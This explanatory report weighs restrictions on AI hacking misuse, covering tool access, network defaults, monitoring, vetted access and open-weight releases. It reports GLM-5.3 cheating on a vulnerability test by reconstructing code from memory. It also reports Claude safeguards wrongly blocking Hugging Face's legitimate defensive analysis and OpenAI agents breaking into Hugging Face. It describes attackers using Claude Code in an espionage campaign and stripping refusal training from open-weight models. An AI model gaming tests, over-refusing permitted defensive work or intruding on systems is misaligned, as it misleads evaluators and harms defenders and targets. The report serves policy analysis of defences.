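Withholding these tools would probably stop some casual misuse but few determined attackers, because anyone can connect a model to a search engine and a compiler. A company has more control over the model than over these tools while the model runs on its own servers, where it can refuse requests, look for attacks and ban users. It loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, the parameters that let anyone run a copy. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best commercial ones at hacking.

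### Who can withhold what

A provider is the company that runs a model for its customers. What it can withhold depends on who runs the model and who runs the tools.

| | Who can withhold the tools | What the model's developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Provider runs the model and the tools | the provider | the model, the tools and the user's account |
| Provider runs the model, customer runs the tools | only the customer | the model and the user's account |
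| User runs an open-weight model and the tools | only the user | nothing, once the weights are public |

ChatGPT Agent is one product whose provider hosts everything. When it launched in July 2025, OpenAI restricted the network requests the agent's terminal could make, for example by allowing it to download only images, certain datasets and related information. OpenAI also blocked websites associated with illicit activity and said it would use automated and human review to look for abuse.

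Customers can also reach a model through a programming interface and supply their own tools, such as a compiler, which the provider can't remove. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* therefore gives customers advice, such as running agents on isolated machines and allowing connections only to approved addresses. This advice protects customers from mistakes by their own agents, but an attacker has no reason to follow it.

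The provider can still see a great deal when users run their own tools, because the model has to read each result before choosing the next action. In the GTG-1002 spying campaign, the attackers connected Claude Code to their own hacking tools, and Anthropic still detected them. Monitoring therefore depends more on hosting the model than on hosting the tools.

The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use the copies they download. AISI points out that monitoring and banning users require control over access, that users can often easily undo a model's refusal training, and that nobody can recall the copies. A developer can still choose when to release the weights. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

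### Defaults, monitoring and vetted users

Turning off network access by default could reduce misuse by unskilled people. RAND thinks some novices could now hack with Claude Code. If it came without network access, they would have to notice this and change a setting, and some would give up. Nobody knows how many, because the trials with novices measured the effect of having AI, not of default settings.

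OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has this kind of default. In the cloud version, a setup script runs with full internet access, and the agent then runs without it, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The customer can switch access on for the whole web or for chosen sites. The versions that run on a user's own computer also keep network access off by default, and users can change this too. When the cloud version first got internet access in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "complex tradeoffs" (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*).

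These defaults were meant to protect well-meaning customers from harm, not to stop customers from attacking others. OpenAI's main example of such harm is prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. OpenAI also warns that an agent could leak code or passwords, or download malware. A customer who wants to attack somebody can turn on network access, and has code execution from the start.

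OpenAI listed the limits on ChatGPT Agent's terminal as protection against prompt injection, but they can also reduce misuse, because a terminal that can only download images and datasets is of little use for attacking a company's server.

More evidence supports monitoring. A provider that can review a whole session, including tool output, is more likely to recognise an attack split into harmless-looking tasks, as GTG-1002's was. Anthropic found and banned hundreds of malicious hackers this way or by similar means, most of whom used Claude Code. The number of attackers it missed is unknown, and detection can come too late, as it did for GTG-1002's first victims.

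Providers can also reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for users they have verified. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot of this in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. In April, OpenAI added further tiers and gave customers in the highest ones access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for additional security abilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It describes a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who uses them.

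This programme restricts the model rather than the tools. A programmer who has never applied can still give Codex a shell and internet access, but the model is more likely to refuse to help with an attack. An identity check can't show what someone intends, but it makes misuse easier to trace.

Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had a comparable model. The count doesn't show how large the head start was, because some of the vulnerabilities found may not have been fixed.

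### The tools are easy to replace

If a provider stopped hosting search and code execution, it would delay an attacker with some technical knowledge by perhaps an afternoon. Fang and colleagues' 2024 scaffold was only 91 lines long, and an attacker can now use a general coding agent instead, along with free compilers and search engines.

Withholding search also doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the model had already found the flaw and used the remembered code only as support, so those successes may not have depended on it.

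Restrictions also affect ordinary programmers, who have much less use for a coding agent that can't run code, and security teams, who need to reproduce attacks to stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on leading Claude models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models for some of the work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that month that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that governments should not prohibit open weights.

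However, Hugging Face could run whatever tools it liked, and its problem was that the models refused its requests. Faster vetting would have solved this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI wants objective criteria so that legitimate defenders of any size can qualify, but a company that has just been hacked may not have time to apply.

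### Training gpt-oss to hack

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with expertise in training models and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes successful behaviour more likely.

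The tasks were 264 CTFs of high-school, university and unclassified difficulty. The model worked in a terminal with security software installed and could also browse the web. To prevent copying, the researchers blocked every site they could identify that had a write-up or the source code of a task. They also blocked pages containing the flag and, with a few exceptions, pages containing the task's name. They saw no cases of cheating with the browser.

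The final tests used five simulated networks and professional-level CTFs that the model had not trained on. Training appeared to raise the CTF score slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" risk level for hacking. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only on biology, not on hacking. In biology, it matched or slightly outperformed DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. The study supports the claim that gpt-oss was worse at hacking than o3, but it can't show whether attackers already had an open-weight model that was better at hacking than gpt-oss.

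The browser made little difference. A language model that classified the attempts found that the agent didn't try to browse in 74% of them, and that browsing found something useful in only 4%. If the 4% is a share of all attempts, browsing helped in about 15% of the attempts that used it. If it is a share of only the attempts that used browsing, browsing helped in about 1% of all attempts. Either way, removing the browser would have prevented few solves, though the researchers didn't test this. In biology, however, the browser accounted for much of the improvement.

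Most failures came from poor general skills. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches. More elaborate methods, such as generating several possible actions and choosing the best, added no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped, but the researchers estimated the model would need 367 per task to solve 75% of the professional CTFs. That many attempts would be practical mainly on a private copy of the target.

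The researchers acknowledge that their scaffold was basic and that a better one might have raised the scores. But gpt-oss performed poorly even with a terminal, a browser and expensive extra training, so withholding tools from it would have prevented little misuse. This result doesn't apply to the much stronger open-weight models of 2026.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI measures the lag by asking how long ago the best commercial models could do what an open-weight model does now. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good on 70 short hacking exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It got about as far on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer networks than exercises. The lag had been six to ten months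 for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI also warned that the lag might not stay this short, because two commercial models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, which came out in August, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

On writing exploits, GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview faster than that. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran both models on the browser flaws in ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a gap small enough to be chance. Anthropic sells a competing product and has argued that GLM-5.3's safeguards are too weak, but these figures make its rival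 look good.

Epoch AI then tested what someone could do with GLM-5.3 without a provider monitoring its use. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model built an attack that worked against six recent Firefox releases and could read files on a person's computer when they opened a web page. This test went further than the Firefox test of Mythos Preview, which covered only the browser's JavaScript engine.

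The harm that follows is harder to predict. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert defends his earlier view that openly releasing a model like Mythos Preview would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. He notes that the Firefox attacker would still have to get victims to a malicious page. But he wrote this in late October, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities, and admits he is nervous about his prediction.

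### Which restrictions would help?

As an invented example, suppose 100 people try to misuse a hosted agent and 45 succeed. If the provider removes the agent's tools, 20 people give up and the other 80 connect their own, which work just as well, so 36 succeed. If the provider instead keeps the tools but makes the model reliably refuse to help with attacks, 20 people again give up and 80 switch to an open-weight model that succeeds 30% of the time, so 24 succeed. If open-weight models catch up and also succeed 45% of the time, that number rises to 36, the same as when the provider removed the tools. The advantage of refusals over removing tools therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

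If the gain came from the tools alone, restricting them would work only if attackers couldn't get them elsewhere, but search engines and compilers are widely available. It would make more sense to change what a search can find, or how long the results stay useful. Epoch AI's attack depended on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which Mozilla could shorten without any AI company's cooperation.

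If the gain came from the model alone, vetting, refusals and monitoring would be the right restrictions for hosted models, and it wouldn't matter much who ran the tools. For open-weight models, developers would have to decide on restrictions before release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't prevent it from helping to develop exploits, and notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

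The experiments on code execution suggest that the gain comes from combining the model with the ability to run code, since stronger models gained more from the same feedback. Removing either would in principle reduce misuse, but a provider can restrict access only to the model. For the same reason, a developer that tests a model only without tools before publishing its weights could badly underestimate what users will be able to do with it a day after release.

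For hosted agents, a provider could leave code execution on and limit which addresses the agent can reach. A short list of approved sites, like the one CAISI uses in its tests, would prevent the agent from attacking outside systems directly while leaving much ordinary programming unaffected. The agent could still write an exploit and test it on a private copy of the target, and a person could then use the exploit elsewhere. To prevent that, the provider would have to recognise the exploit while the model was still working on it.
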